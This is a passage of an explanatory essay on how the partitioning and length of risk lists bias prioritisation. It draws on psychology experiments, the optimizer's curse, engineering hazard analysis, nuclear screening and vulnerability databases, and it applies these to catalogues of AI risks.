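In one of the original experiments, Fox and colleagues found that people choosing sweets spread their choices across the bowls, so the arrangement of the bowls affected what they took. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) later tested this in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, in three experiments with 300 people, and found no such effect in adults, even when they followed the original method closely. They do not dispute partition dependence in general, but their result suggests that it may not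 occur every time someone sorts options into groups. The evidence is much stronger for dividing a budget than for picking sweets from bowls.

### What knowledge does

Fox and Clemen found in two studies that people who knew more about a subject were less influenced by how a list was divided. In a third study, leading experts in decision analysis still showed this bias, although avoiding biased estimates is part of their work.

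Other evidence on experience is mixed. Fox and colleagues reported a weaker bias among people with more relevant experience. Li repeated the study and found the bias, but no detectable effect of experience. Ding and Feldman cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters chose job candidates who varied more on whichever attribute the researchers had used to group them, such as gender, nationality or university. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment in which primary care providers were less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these were grouped under one heading than when each was listed separately.

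The way a list is divided may sway specialists in AI risk more than it sways mechanics or doctors. A mechanic finds out every week why cars did not start, and a doctor sees many patients recover or return. Researchers who study how AI systems might escape human control have few past cases to check their estimates against. According to Fox and Clemen, people who know less about how the likelihoods of the listed items differ stay closer to giving each item an equal share of the probability.

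### When only the wording changes

A question can suggest a division of the possibilities without listing them. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. People gave higher estimates in response to the first wording.

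In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, using preregistered methods and analysis. The average estimate for Sunday was 32% with the first wording and 27% with the second. The effect was larger for a question about a job applicant, for which people had read part of a recommendation letter. They gave the applicant a 60% chance when asked whether she would get the offer, and 48% when the question drew attention to all ten candidates. The wording made no reliable difference to answers about share prices.

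The effect also did not carry over to a decision in the repeat. In the original research, 23% of people took a risky bet after the first wording and 11% after the second. In the repeat, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference small enough to be chance. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) assesses the work for the peer-review platform Peer Community in Registered Reports. It counts seven effects that were smaller than the originals but in the same direction, one that matched its original, and two that did not differ reliably from zero.

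The wording of a single survey question about AI therefore probably matters less than the older studies suggested. The financial aid results are much stronger, perhaps because participants had to write a number beside every category.

### Budgets, shortlists and separate ratings

Partition dependence should matter most when people divide a fixed total. If a foundation splits one category into three, any extra money for those three must come from other categories. Surveys that ask experts to choose the three most important risks have a related problem even when nobody is biased. If someone picked three of the 24 MIT subdomains at random, the chance of including at least one from AI system safety would be 60%, compared with 24% for misinformation. If they picked three of the seven domains instead, each domain would have a 43% chance of being included.

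Splitting a subject can also lower its rank. Suppose 100 experts have one vote each, and 60 of them consider AI system safety the greatest concern. If those 60 votes divide equally among its six subdomains, each subdomain receives 10. The other 40 experts might all vote for the cyberattacks and weapons subdomain, which would then rank first even though most of the panel had a different priority. A foundation can avoid this by adding up the votes for each domain before comparing subdomains.

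Rating each risk separately avoids dividing a fixed total among them. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, an expert could give one risk a high severity score without lowering any other. The rating can still depend on how the risk is described, as support theory predicts, because examples in an entry bring more evidence to mind. And if a funder then gives each risk money in proportion to its score, the number of entries matters again. Six subdomains with a score of 3 each would together receive three times as much as two subdomains with the same score.

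### Influenza and the pandemic that came

The British government plans for emergencies using a catalogue of risks called the national risk assessment. Before 2020 the assessment had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases, meaning new infections such as SARS. Covid-19 was a new infection like those in the second entry, but it became a pandemic like the one in the first.

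In a statement on its first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) says that officials had long planned for an influenza pandemic, but that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024), a news article that quotes the report, says that the influenza plan dated from 2011 and lacked adaptability. Officials had not considered an emerging disease that reached pandemic scale and required contact tracing as a first step. They also had not rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, mandatory social distancing or lockdowns.

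The Inquiry says the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the office responsible for emergency planning, made a "fundamental error" by leaving such a scenario out of the risk assessments. It considers that another coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after the SARS and MERS outbreaks. Bruce Mann, a former senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that planning for a pandemic of a new disease had been "wholly inadequate", the BBC reported.

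This case shows how a danger can be missed when it fits neither of two entries, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the failure, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also criticises the number and complexity of the institutions responsible for planning. Merging the entries would not have been enough if officials had then described the combined risk only in terms of influenza. The Inquiry recommends that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, which would require officials to consider several versions of a risk within one entry. The UK government says it has since strengthened the assessment and opened it to more outside challenge.

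Adding entries would reduce the chance of another such omission, but it could create the opposite bias. If officials listed ten kinds of pandemic and only one entry for electricity grid failure, a committee dividing its budget across the list would probably give pandemics too much, just as people gave more financial aid to whichever income range had more brackets. If the list had an entry for influenza but none for a new virus on the same scale, the committee would probably give the new virus too little, just as the students gave too little weight to ignition faults when the diagram left them out.

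## When a longer list leads to better choices and when to worse ones

Even a committee not inclined to give every risk an equal share would have trouble with a long list, because its estimates of each risk's importance contain errors, and every extra entry is another chance for a large error. But a longer list is also more likely to include an important risk. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much work goes into assessing each entry.

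### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this tendency and showed that it arises even when every estimate is right on average.

Suppose ten risks are equally important and an expert scores each one separately. Some scores will be too high and others too low, and the top-ranked risk will usually be one whose score was too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, Smith and Winkler calculate that the top score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 1.9 for the 24 MIT subdomains and 2.5 for a list of 100. If a survey's average severity ratings had a standard error of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and all 24 subdomains were equally severe, the highest rating would be about 0.4 points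 too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume a bell curve. The top scorer's score is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the top scorer is overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart and found an overestimate of 0.54 (corrected in 2007 from 0.22 because of a mistake in the original simulation). The top scorer was the best option 73% of the time. The overestimate almost disappeared (0.07) only when the gap reached three standard deviations.

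Errors that many entries share change their ranking less than separate errors in each score would. For example, if an expert expects AI to advance faster than it will, most of her scores will be too high.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about their choice but doesn't mean they chose badly. A foundation that funds work on the top-scoring risk should expect that risk to turn out smaller than its score suggested. But if all the scores are equally reliable, the foundation has no reason to prefer the second-ranked risk.

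### What extra entries add

To see whether a longer list helps, one has to look at the true importance of the top scorer instead of its score. Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, worked this out for problems such as how many job candidates a university should interview. Let t² be the variance of true importance across the entries, s² the variance of the errors, and m(n) the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. The top score is then, on average, m(n)√(t² + s²) above the mean. Only a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of that lead is real, so

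true value of the top pick = m(n) × t² / √(t² + s²)

This rises with n because m(n) does. If a foundation can assess each entry as well on a long list as on a short one, a longer list gives it a better top pick, even though the overestimate also grows.

The gains from examining more candidates shrink quickly. Skufca and ben-Avraham give the example of a committee that should examine 10 candidates. If each examination cost a tenth as much, the committee should examine 70, but m(n) would rise only from 1.54 to 2.38.

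### When assessment time is limited

As a list grows, most organizations have to assess each entry less carefully. Suppose a foundation has 100 hours to assess the whole list and divides them equally among n entries. Suppose also that one hour's work on an entry leaves an error variance ten times the variance of true importance, and that doubling the hours halves the error variance. With t = 1, s² = 0.1n. These figures are invented for illustration. The table shows the results in standard deviations of true importance above the average entry.

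| Entries assessed | True value of top pick, same care for each entry (s² = 1) | True value of top pick, 100 hours in total | Score of top pick, 100 hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 13 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 1.38 | 1.06 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 8.3 |

With 100 hours to divide among the entries, the best list length is about 13. Beyond that, adding entries leaves less time for each one and makes the choice worse. The foundation would not notice this from its own results, because the winning score keeps rising. The top risk on a list of 100 looks more than three times as impressive as the top risk on a list of 13, but is actually about a third less important.

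The model implies that a foundation with a list of 100 entries and time for only one round of assessment would do better to assess only 13 entries, chosen at random, than to spend an hour on each of the 100.

The best length depends on the hours available. With 1,000 hours, it would be a little over 50 entries instead of 13. The model also assumes that entries on a long list are as important, on average, as those on a short one. If authors list the most serious risks first and then add minor ones, the best length is shorter. It is longer if extra hours hardly reduce the errors, as may happen with questions that nobody knows how to investigate, because spreading the time over more entries then hardly increases them.

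The assumption that matters most is that the risks' importance follows a bell curve, which implies that the most important of 100 risks is not dramatically more important than the most important of ten. But a few of the risks in the MIT repository could outweigh all the others combined. Skufca and ben-Avraham show that when values are this uneven, the value of the best option can grow as a power of the list's length. In one such case, with perfect measurement, a list ten times as long has a top entry about three times as valuable. Leaving entries out then does much more harm, and the largest risks may also be easier to recognize at a glance.

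### Looking twice

The foundation can do better by dividing its time unevenly among the entries. Suppose it spends half an hour on each of the 100 entries, then five hours on each of the ten with the highest scores. The total is still 100 hours, but the true value of the final pick is about 1.2, compared with 0.76 from assessing all 100 equally and 1.10 from the best single round.

The quick look is very inaccurate, with an error variance 20 times that of true importance. It still helps because the foundation doesn't rely on it for the final choice. The ten that pass it are somewhat better than average, and the foundation then uses mainly the longer assessment to tell them apart. Horizon scanners, who search for emerging issues, work in stages for much the same reason.

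But in the example, this sift drops the most important of the 100 risks before the second round more than three-quarters of the time. That may be acceptable for a foundation that wants one good project, but it would be a serious failure for a government trying not to miss the next pandemic. The government would have to keep more entries for the second round or use a better first test, such as the written criteria that engineers apply.

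### When checking becomes the bottleneck

How tight the limit is depends on how quickly people can check entries compared with how quickly they can add them. Some evidence from science in general suggests that AI is widening this gap. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

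*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), a news article on the study, reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If so, a laboratory with a growing backlog has more good experiments to choose from but must put more effort into choosing.

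The survey did not ask about AI risks, but they raise a similar problem. A language model can suggest a hundred new risk entries in a few minutes, while a research team may need months to find out whether one of them is serious. Some entries are much easier to check than others, however. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in fields that work entirely on computers can test their ideas there too. Researchers can test on a computer whether a chatbot leaks email addresses, but not whether relying on AI will, over twenty years, make people worse at running their own lives.

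### Entries with unequal evidence

Some entries in a catalogue will have good evidence behind their scores, and others will rest on little more than opinion. A simple ranking favours the weakly supported entries because their scores vary more. Those scored far too high will be at the top of the list, and few readers will notice the ones scored far too low at the bottom.

The usual correction is shrinkage, which means pulling each score toward the average, and pulling harder when the evidence is weak:

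adjusted estimate = average + t²/(t² + s²) × (score − average)

Suppose risks score 50 on average and their true importance has a standard deviation of 10 points. AI-enabled fraud scores 66, based on police and bank records, with a standard error of 5. Loss of human agency scores 80, based on a few experts' impressions, with a standard error of 20. The adjustment keeps 100/125, or 0.8, of fraud's distance from the average, which gives an estimate of about 63. It keeps only 100/500, or 0.2, of the distance for loss of agency, whose estimate falls to 56 and now ranks below fraud.

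If all the scores had the same standard error, they would all shrink by the same fraction and their order would not change. Shrinkage would then only correct what the foundation expects from its top pick. When the standard errors differ, shrinkage can also change which risk the foundation picks.

Suppose a list has 50 well-studied risks, scored with a standard error of s = 1, and 50 speculative ones, scored with s = 2. Both groups are equally important on average, and true importance has a standard deviation of t = 1 in each. On average, the top-scoring speculative risk will score 5.0 but have a true value of 1.0, while the top-scoring well-studied risk will score only 3.2 but have a true value of 1.6. The bias does not depend on these particular numbers.

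Smith and Winkler call adjustments of this kind "disciplined skepticism". To apply them to the MIT repository, a foundation would have to collect a score for each entry and a measure of its uncertainty.

### Are estimates of extinction risk inflated?

A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, shows how much this correction can matter. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats by their chance of wiping out humanity. Most of the simulated threats have a tiny true probability, and a few have a larger one. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two thirds of the time, a spread titotal based on how widely experts disagree.

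In a typical run, the estimated probability of the top-ranked threat was more than 50,000 times too high. When titotal made half the threats better understood than the others, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was really only a quarter as dangerous. The post concludes that people have probably overestimated the chance of extinction from AI, perhaps enormously, compared with better-studied threats such as asteroids.

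One objection is that this lowers an estimate without any new information about the threat. titotal answers that coming first in a very uncertain ranking is itself information. Companies at an auction reason similarly when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often whoever overestimated its value most.

The commenter dan.pandori replied that the choice of numbers fully explained the result, since the true probabilities in the simulation varied far less than the errors. The arithmetic supports this. With 100 entries, the top error is about 2.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the top estimate should be up to 100,000 times too high. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the size of the errors titotal assumed. In a further simulation with smaller errors and more varied threats, titotal still found a typical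 overestimate of more than 100 times. The upward bias is therefore robust, though its size could vary enormously.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected to applying the model to AI because it leaves almost no room for threats that really are probable, and no way for evidence to correct an early mistake. He argued that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that later evidence, such as the hacking abilities of current models, had strengthened the case. titotal's post suggests instead that a small, closely connected community made the early estimates and passed its errors on to others. A simulation can't settle this disagreement about where people's beliefs came from. The factor of 50,000 is not a good reason to divide anyone's estimate for AI by that amount.

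Surprising estimates are also hard to correct in any ranking of AI risks. Jim Buhler pointed out that a donor comparing health charities knows roughly how well such programmes usually work, and can adjust a surprising result toward that average. He saw no comparable average for extinction risks. Ben-Haim raises the same problem for Bayesian corrections in general, because someone has to supply the starting probabilities.

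The average of the other entries in a catalogue could serve as a substitute, but it depends on how finely the catalogue divides risks. If a catalogue splits one minor privacy problem into eight entries, they lower the average, which lowers the adjusted estimate of every weakly supported risk. A foundation that averaged over the 24 subdomains would get a different correction than if it averaged over the 1,725 entries.

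Shrinkage also corrects only the estimated size of a risk. Jack_S added that a very uncertain threat can still be a good subject for research, because the findings could change what many other people work on. Loss of human agency fell behind fraud once its score was adjusted, but it might still be the better one to study.

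## How engineers find hazards and keep long lists usable

Safety engineers also work with long lists. A workshop on one design of roll-on, roll-off ship produced 647 accident scenarios, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's *Study Investigating the Safety of Ammonia as Fuel on Ships*. That is more than a third as many entries as in the MIT repository, which covers all of AI. But all 647 scenarios concern the same ship, so engineers can compare them and see which parts of the design they have not yet examined.

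### One braking system, three methods

A car's forward collision avoidance system monitors the road with a radar and a camera. A collision controller estimates how likely a crash is and warns the driver. If the driver does not react, it signals a brake controller, which calculates the right pressure and applies the brakes. Engineers could search this system for hazards with any of three common methods.

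HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry of the early 1960s. A team states the purpose of each part of a design, applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to identify possible deviations, and looks for the causes and consequences of each. For example, if a car's brake signal comes late, the car hits the obstacle, while an early signal makes it brake for no reason and "more" braking than intended may hurt a passenger. According to the NSW Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2023), engineers carry out a HAZOP during final design, before construction starts, which saves the expense of adding safety systems later.

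HAZOP teams look for departures from the design, so they can overlook harm from a system that works as intended (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023, *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*). For example, a car might correctly detect a large box in the road, brake hard as designed, and be hit by the lorry behind.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing the ways each component can fail, then trace the effects on the whole system. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied it to a braking system like this one. In one row of their table, a software defect in the component that calculates brake pressure stops the automatic brake from working properly, and the car may collide. Engineers usually also score each failure to decide which to fix first.

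FMEA deals with one cause at a time. If the radar fails, the camera can take over, and vice versa, so each failure may look tolerable by itself even though heavy snow could blind both at once.

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, starts from unacceptable losses, such as a death, and works back to the commands that could lead to them. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. For each command, analysts ask what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, asking when braking is dangerous should lead analysts to consider a lorry following behind. STPA concentrates on the worst cases, while Heikkilä and colleagues note that HAZOP teams also record deviations with no serious consequences.

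### Why an engineer's list comes to an end

Sulaman and colleagues used an STPA table with 14 commands and signals and six ways for each to go wrong, which makes 84 boxes. They marked 41 of the boxes as hazardous, but many of these described the same danger, so the final list had only 22 hazards. For example, a brake signal that never comes and one that comes too late share an entry because both end in a collision.

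Readers can also see what the analysts ruled out. The analysts entered "N/A" (not applicable) in the box for cases where giving the brake command is unsafe. A reader who realises that braking could be dangerous with a lorry close behind can find that box and object. Readers of a risk catalogue can't check for omissions this way, because nobody has worked out in advance how many questions there are to answer.

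The number of boxes depends on where the analysts draw the edge of the system. Heikkilä and colleagues report that STPA guidance suggests drawing it around the parts the designers control. In HAZOP, the team may invent as many guide words as it likes but has to settle on them before it starts.

### What separate teams find

Systematic searches still miss hazards. Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, but only 13 appeared on both lists. Each method missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards found in total.

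The overlap also allows a rough guess at how many hazards neither method found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning here gives

estimated total = 21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36

which would mean that about six hazards escaped both methods. This is probably too low, because it assumes that a hazard found with one method is no easier to find with the other. The counts also depend on granularity, since two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two in the FMEA.

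Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results. Heikkilä and colleagues concluded much the same about HAZOP and STPA after two small teams analysed a driverless vehicle that moves shipping containers. But the teams had exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their findings more alike. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for VTT, a Finnish research centre, reports that in some systems STPA has revealed faults that older methods had not.

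A larger test compared teams instead of methods. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Their scenarios differed considerably in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. The teams agreed much less about how often these accidents would happen. The table shows the highest and lowest estimates for four of them.

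| Accident | Most frequent estimate | Least frequent estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 480 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 125 years | Once in 77,000 years | 615 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years | 33 |
| Ten-inch pipe ruptures | Once in 220,000 years | Once in 1.25 million years | 6 |

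The teams disagreed partly because they included different things in the same entry. For a major leak from the pipe that feeds the plant, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. Teams also used different failure statistics, or took different numbers from the same source, and they disagreed about what "catastrophic" and "likely" meant. Still, the six teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely.

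This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to rank risks, since a ranking can stay the same despite large errors in the underlying estimates. But these specialists had plant documents, a site visit and decades of records on pipes and tanks. Experts who rate AI risks have much less information. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn that the agreement on major accidents doesn't extend to the smaller hazards that matter for preventing accidents, which some methods detect much better than others.

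Schmidt and Herbig (2019) found less agreement in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, which compared HAZOP studies from sites running nominally the same process. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Their explanation is that HAZOP structures and documents a team's judgement but does not make it objective.

Hospitals can check a list of hazards against incidents from before or after it was written. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two hospital teams in England to do an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses patients never received, the most common problem in the reports.

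A team that reviews each step staff take to give a drug may overlook the possibility that nobody gives it. A HAZOP team would have identified this possibility at once by applying the guide word "no". The hospital records are incomplete because staff don't report every incident, but they revealed a mistake that the teams might never have found through more discussion.

### Nuclear plants: a long list and a reason for every cut

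Nuclear engineers make their first list long on purpose. They have to consider external hazards, which include earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Screening and Prioritization* describes a standard starting list of at least 68 such hazards. Engineers supplement it with information about the site, such as its distance from rivers, dams and factories. They then remove the hazards that do not matter there and document which criterion for removal each one met.

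*Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) divides the screening criteria for the country's two nuclear sites, Doel and Tihange, into qualitative and quantitative ones. The qualitative criteria include how severe a hazard is, how quickly it develops and how far away it is. Engineers could use such criteria to rule out avalanches at a site in flat country, or riverbank erosion so slow that staff would have years to respond, without estimating a probability for either. The quantitative criteria concern frequency and take more work, so it makes sense to apply them to the hazards that remain.

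Engineers can also merge a hazard into a broader one. High tides, storm surges and wind-driven waves can all go under external flooding if the plant would respond to them in the same way. This is a clearer rule than merging entries with similar wording, as compilers of published risk lists have to do.

Countries screen hazards differently. The OECD NEA's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, which covers countries including Canada, Germany, Finland, Russia, Switzerland and the United States, identifies good practice as well as gaps in how the screening criteria are specified.

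Combinations of hazards are harder to screen because there are so many. A list of 68 hazards has 2,278 possible pairs and more than 50,000 groups of three. The European research project ASAMPSA_E included combinations in its list of external hazards, and CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project lists them among the events that a plant's safety assessment should define and estimate.

Engineers reduce the number by asking why two hazards would occur together. One may cause the other, as when an earthquake sets off a tsunami, or both may have the same cause, as when a storm brings high winds and flooding. If neither is true, they can coincide only by chance. Suppose two unrelated hazards each occur once in 1,000 years and last one day. The frequency with which they overlap is roughly

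1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 2/365

or about once in 180 million years. A pair with a causal link can be almost as frequent as the event that starts it.

The order of screening therefore matters. If engineers remove a distant landslide from the list because it cannot reach the reactor, they may never consider an earthquake that damages the plant and also causes the landslide, which brings down the power lines. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the same earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and caused the tsunami that flooded its backup generators.

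Screening hazards one at a time can also discard many small risks that add up to a much larger one. Suppose the rule is to drop any hazard that would damage a reactor less than once in ten million years. If 50 of the dropped hazards were only just below that limit, together they could damage it about once in 200,000 years.

### Risks that look acceptable one at a time

Clemens (2000), a safety engineer, argued in the magazine *Professional Safety* that hazard lists routinely hide the total risk, because analysts compare each hazard with a limit separately. For independent hazards with small probabilities, the chance that at least one causes an accident is close to the sum of the separate chances. Suppose a factory tolerates any hazard with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in a year. If it has 30 independent hazards at 1 in 2,000 each, every one passes, but the chance of a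 fatal accident is about 1.5% a year.

A system with a long list of hazards is not necessarily more dangerous than one with a short list. Clemens points out that many of the hazards may be trivial, and that the list may be long only because the analyst was thorough, in which case careful work makes the system look worse. He recommends that analysts describe how they searched, in enough detail for an independent reviewer to judge how thorough they were.

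An analyst can also hide a hazard by splitting it. In Clemens's example, a vehicle loses a front wheel at highway speed, the driver cannot steer, and the crash is fatal. If that risk is unacceptable, the analyst can instead list failures of the wheel's parts, such as a stud whose threads no longer hold its nut. When one stud fails, the others take the load, so each stud's entry looks harmless. The fatal crash is no longer on the list, but the analysis looks more detailed than before.

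When people divide a budget among the entries on a list, splitting a subject into several entries tends to bring it more money. But if a funder compares each entry with a threshold, a risk split into ten entries may get nothing because each one falls below the threshold. AI-assisted fraud, for example, could be split into finding a victim's relatives online, copying a voice and writing a convincing script. Each step looks minor on its own, but a criminal can combine them.

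Adding up the entries in a catalogue of AI risks would not correct this. Clemens's sum works for hazards that do not cause one another, but the risks in AI catalogues overlap and often cause one another, so a total would count some dangers twice. A compiler would first have to rewrite the entries to describe separate accidents.

Clemens offers a format for that, in which a typical hazard description names a source, a mechanism and an outcome, or at least lets the reader infer them. In his example, inert gas (the source) leaks and displaces the oxygen in a confined space (the mechanism), and someone inside suffocates (the outcome). "Lack of testing diversity" names only part of a source. A complete version might say that developers test a medical chatbot only in English, miss its errors in Spanish, and expose Spanish-speaking patients to dangerous advice. An expert could begin to judge how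 likely and severe that is.

### Safety clutter

Long lists also create work. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways clutter builds up according to the 2018 paper. Organizations duplicate activities that serve the same purpose, apply rules to people they don't suit, or specify simple precautions in too much detail. Companies often add a requirement after an accident or under outside pressure, but they rarely have occasion to remove one.

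Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety specialists and visited 11 building sites. They identified 11 types of safety clutter and distinguished useful activities done badly from activities that have little value however they are done. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) quotes a safety coordinator on an example of clutter, a policy that is "still there, but it does not match what we actually do now".

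Critics of clutter argue that it takes time from the few precautions that prevent deaths, and that completed paperwork can give managers false confidence. However, Raheemy and colleagues say that researchers have not yet shown that clutter directly causes serious injuries. They also warn that organizations that remove too much may weaken real protection.

A risk catalogue causes clutter only if someone has to respond to its entries. Adding a row to a spreadsheet takes almost no effort, but if a company made each of its AI projects answer 1,725 questions, most of the questions would be irrelevant. A tool that sorts invoices, for example, does not need a plan for users becoming emotionally dependent on it.

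### Software flaws: listing more than anyone can assess

Software security has a list of publicly disclosed flaws that is growing faster than people can analyse it. Each entry, known as a CVE, identifies one flaw. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs for the US government, used to aim to add details to every entry, including a severity score and the products affected. *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* (NIST, 2026) explains that growth in submissions led NIST to drop this aim. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST's staff analysed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024.

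Since April 15, 2026, NIST has prioritized entries that meet set criteria. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one criterion is that the flaw appears in a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities maintained by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Entries that don't meet the criteria stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved the backlog of entries published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely produces its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has supplied one.

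The change lets NIST list every flaw without assessing each one, so its analysts no longer have to spread their time more thinly as the list grows. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it lets anyone request an analysis by email. But this depends on users noticing that a low-priority flaw matters to them, which a hospital with a small IT department may not do.

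A severity score also doesn't measure how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Security teams can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched flaws and attackers will use 30 of them. Patching the 500 with the highest severity scores might fix 25 of the 30, or one for every 20 patches. Patching the 50 that attackers seem most likely to use might fix 20 of the 30, or one for every 2.5 patches. The second policy takes 450 fewer patches but leaves ten dangerous flaws open instead of five. Which policy is better depends on how much patches and break-ins cost. The company can count the unnecessary patches and missed flaws afterwards, because researchers can often detect attacks and link them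 to particular flaws.

It would be a mistake to apply CISA's criterion to some AI risks. Evidence that attackers have already used a software flaw is a good reason to fix it, because thousands of other organizations can still install the patch after the first attack. But if people waited for an AI system to escape human control on a large scale before working on that risk, they might not recover from the first case.

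### What AI risk catalogues lack

Engineers can keep their hazard lists manageable because they have a bounded system, someone responsible for each hazard, records of failures, and a way to close an entry. AI risk catalogues mostly lack all four, though some of their entries come close to having them.

A hospital that uses one chatbot to answer patients' questions has a bounded system, so its staff could list the chatbot's functions, apply guide words to each and know when they had finished. The MIT repository has no such limit because it covers every AI system in every setting. General-purpose models also make HAZOP in particular harder, because a team can't look for deviations from a model's purpose when users keep finding new purposes for it.

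Responsibility is clearest for software flaws, where the company that wrote the program can usually issue a patch. A developer could likewise take responsibility for a chatbot that leaks email addresses, but no single company or ministry could take responsibility for competition between developers or the loss of a shared reality. The MIT repository lists the source of each risk but not who should act on it.

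Failure data exist for some AI risks. Testers can try thousands of times to extract an email address from a model, and journalists report many cases of fraud. But analysts have no failure rates for unprecedented harms, so a frequency threshold like those in nuclear screening would be a guess.

Closing an entry may be the hardest of the four. A company can install a patch and treat that flaw as fixed, but developers who stop one model from leaking personal data may find the same problem in the next, so the entry has to stay open or specify the models it covers. Engineers face a milder version of this problem when a plant changes, so they repeat their studies. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), which examined oil and gas facilities in Indonesia, found that repeat studies identified safeguards more completely over time.

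A foundation can still use the part of nuclear practice that needs the least data. It could treat the MIT repository as engineers treat their list of 68 external hazards, and first define what research it wants to fund, such as work on medical chatbots over the next five years. Its staff could then drop the entries irrelevant to medical chatbots and write a one-line reason for each group. Before discarding a subdomain, they could check it paired with each of the others. The 24 subdomains make 276 pairs, few enough for a small team to go through in a few days. For example, staff might dismiss competition between developers as irrelevant to a hospital unless they considered it together with lack of robustness, since a company under competitive pressure might release a medical model before testing it properly.

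## How horizon scanning turns many candidates into a few

Nuclear engineers start from a standard list of known hazards, but horizon scanners look for issues that few people have noticed yet, so they must build a list before they can cut it down. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at the University of Cambridge, has led a yearly scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife since 2009, and researchers in other fields have adopted his procedure.

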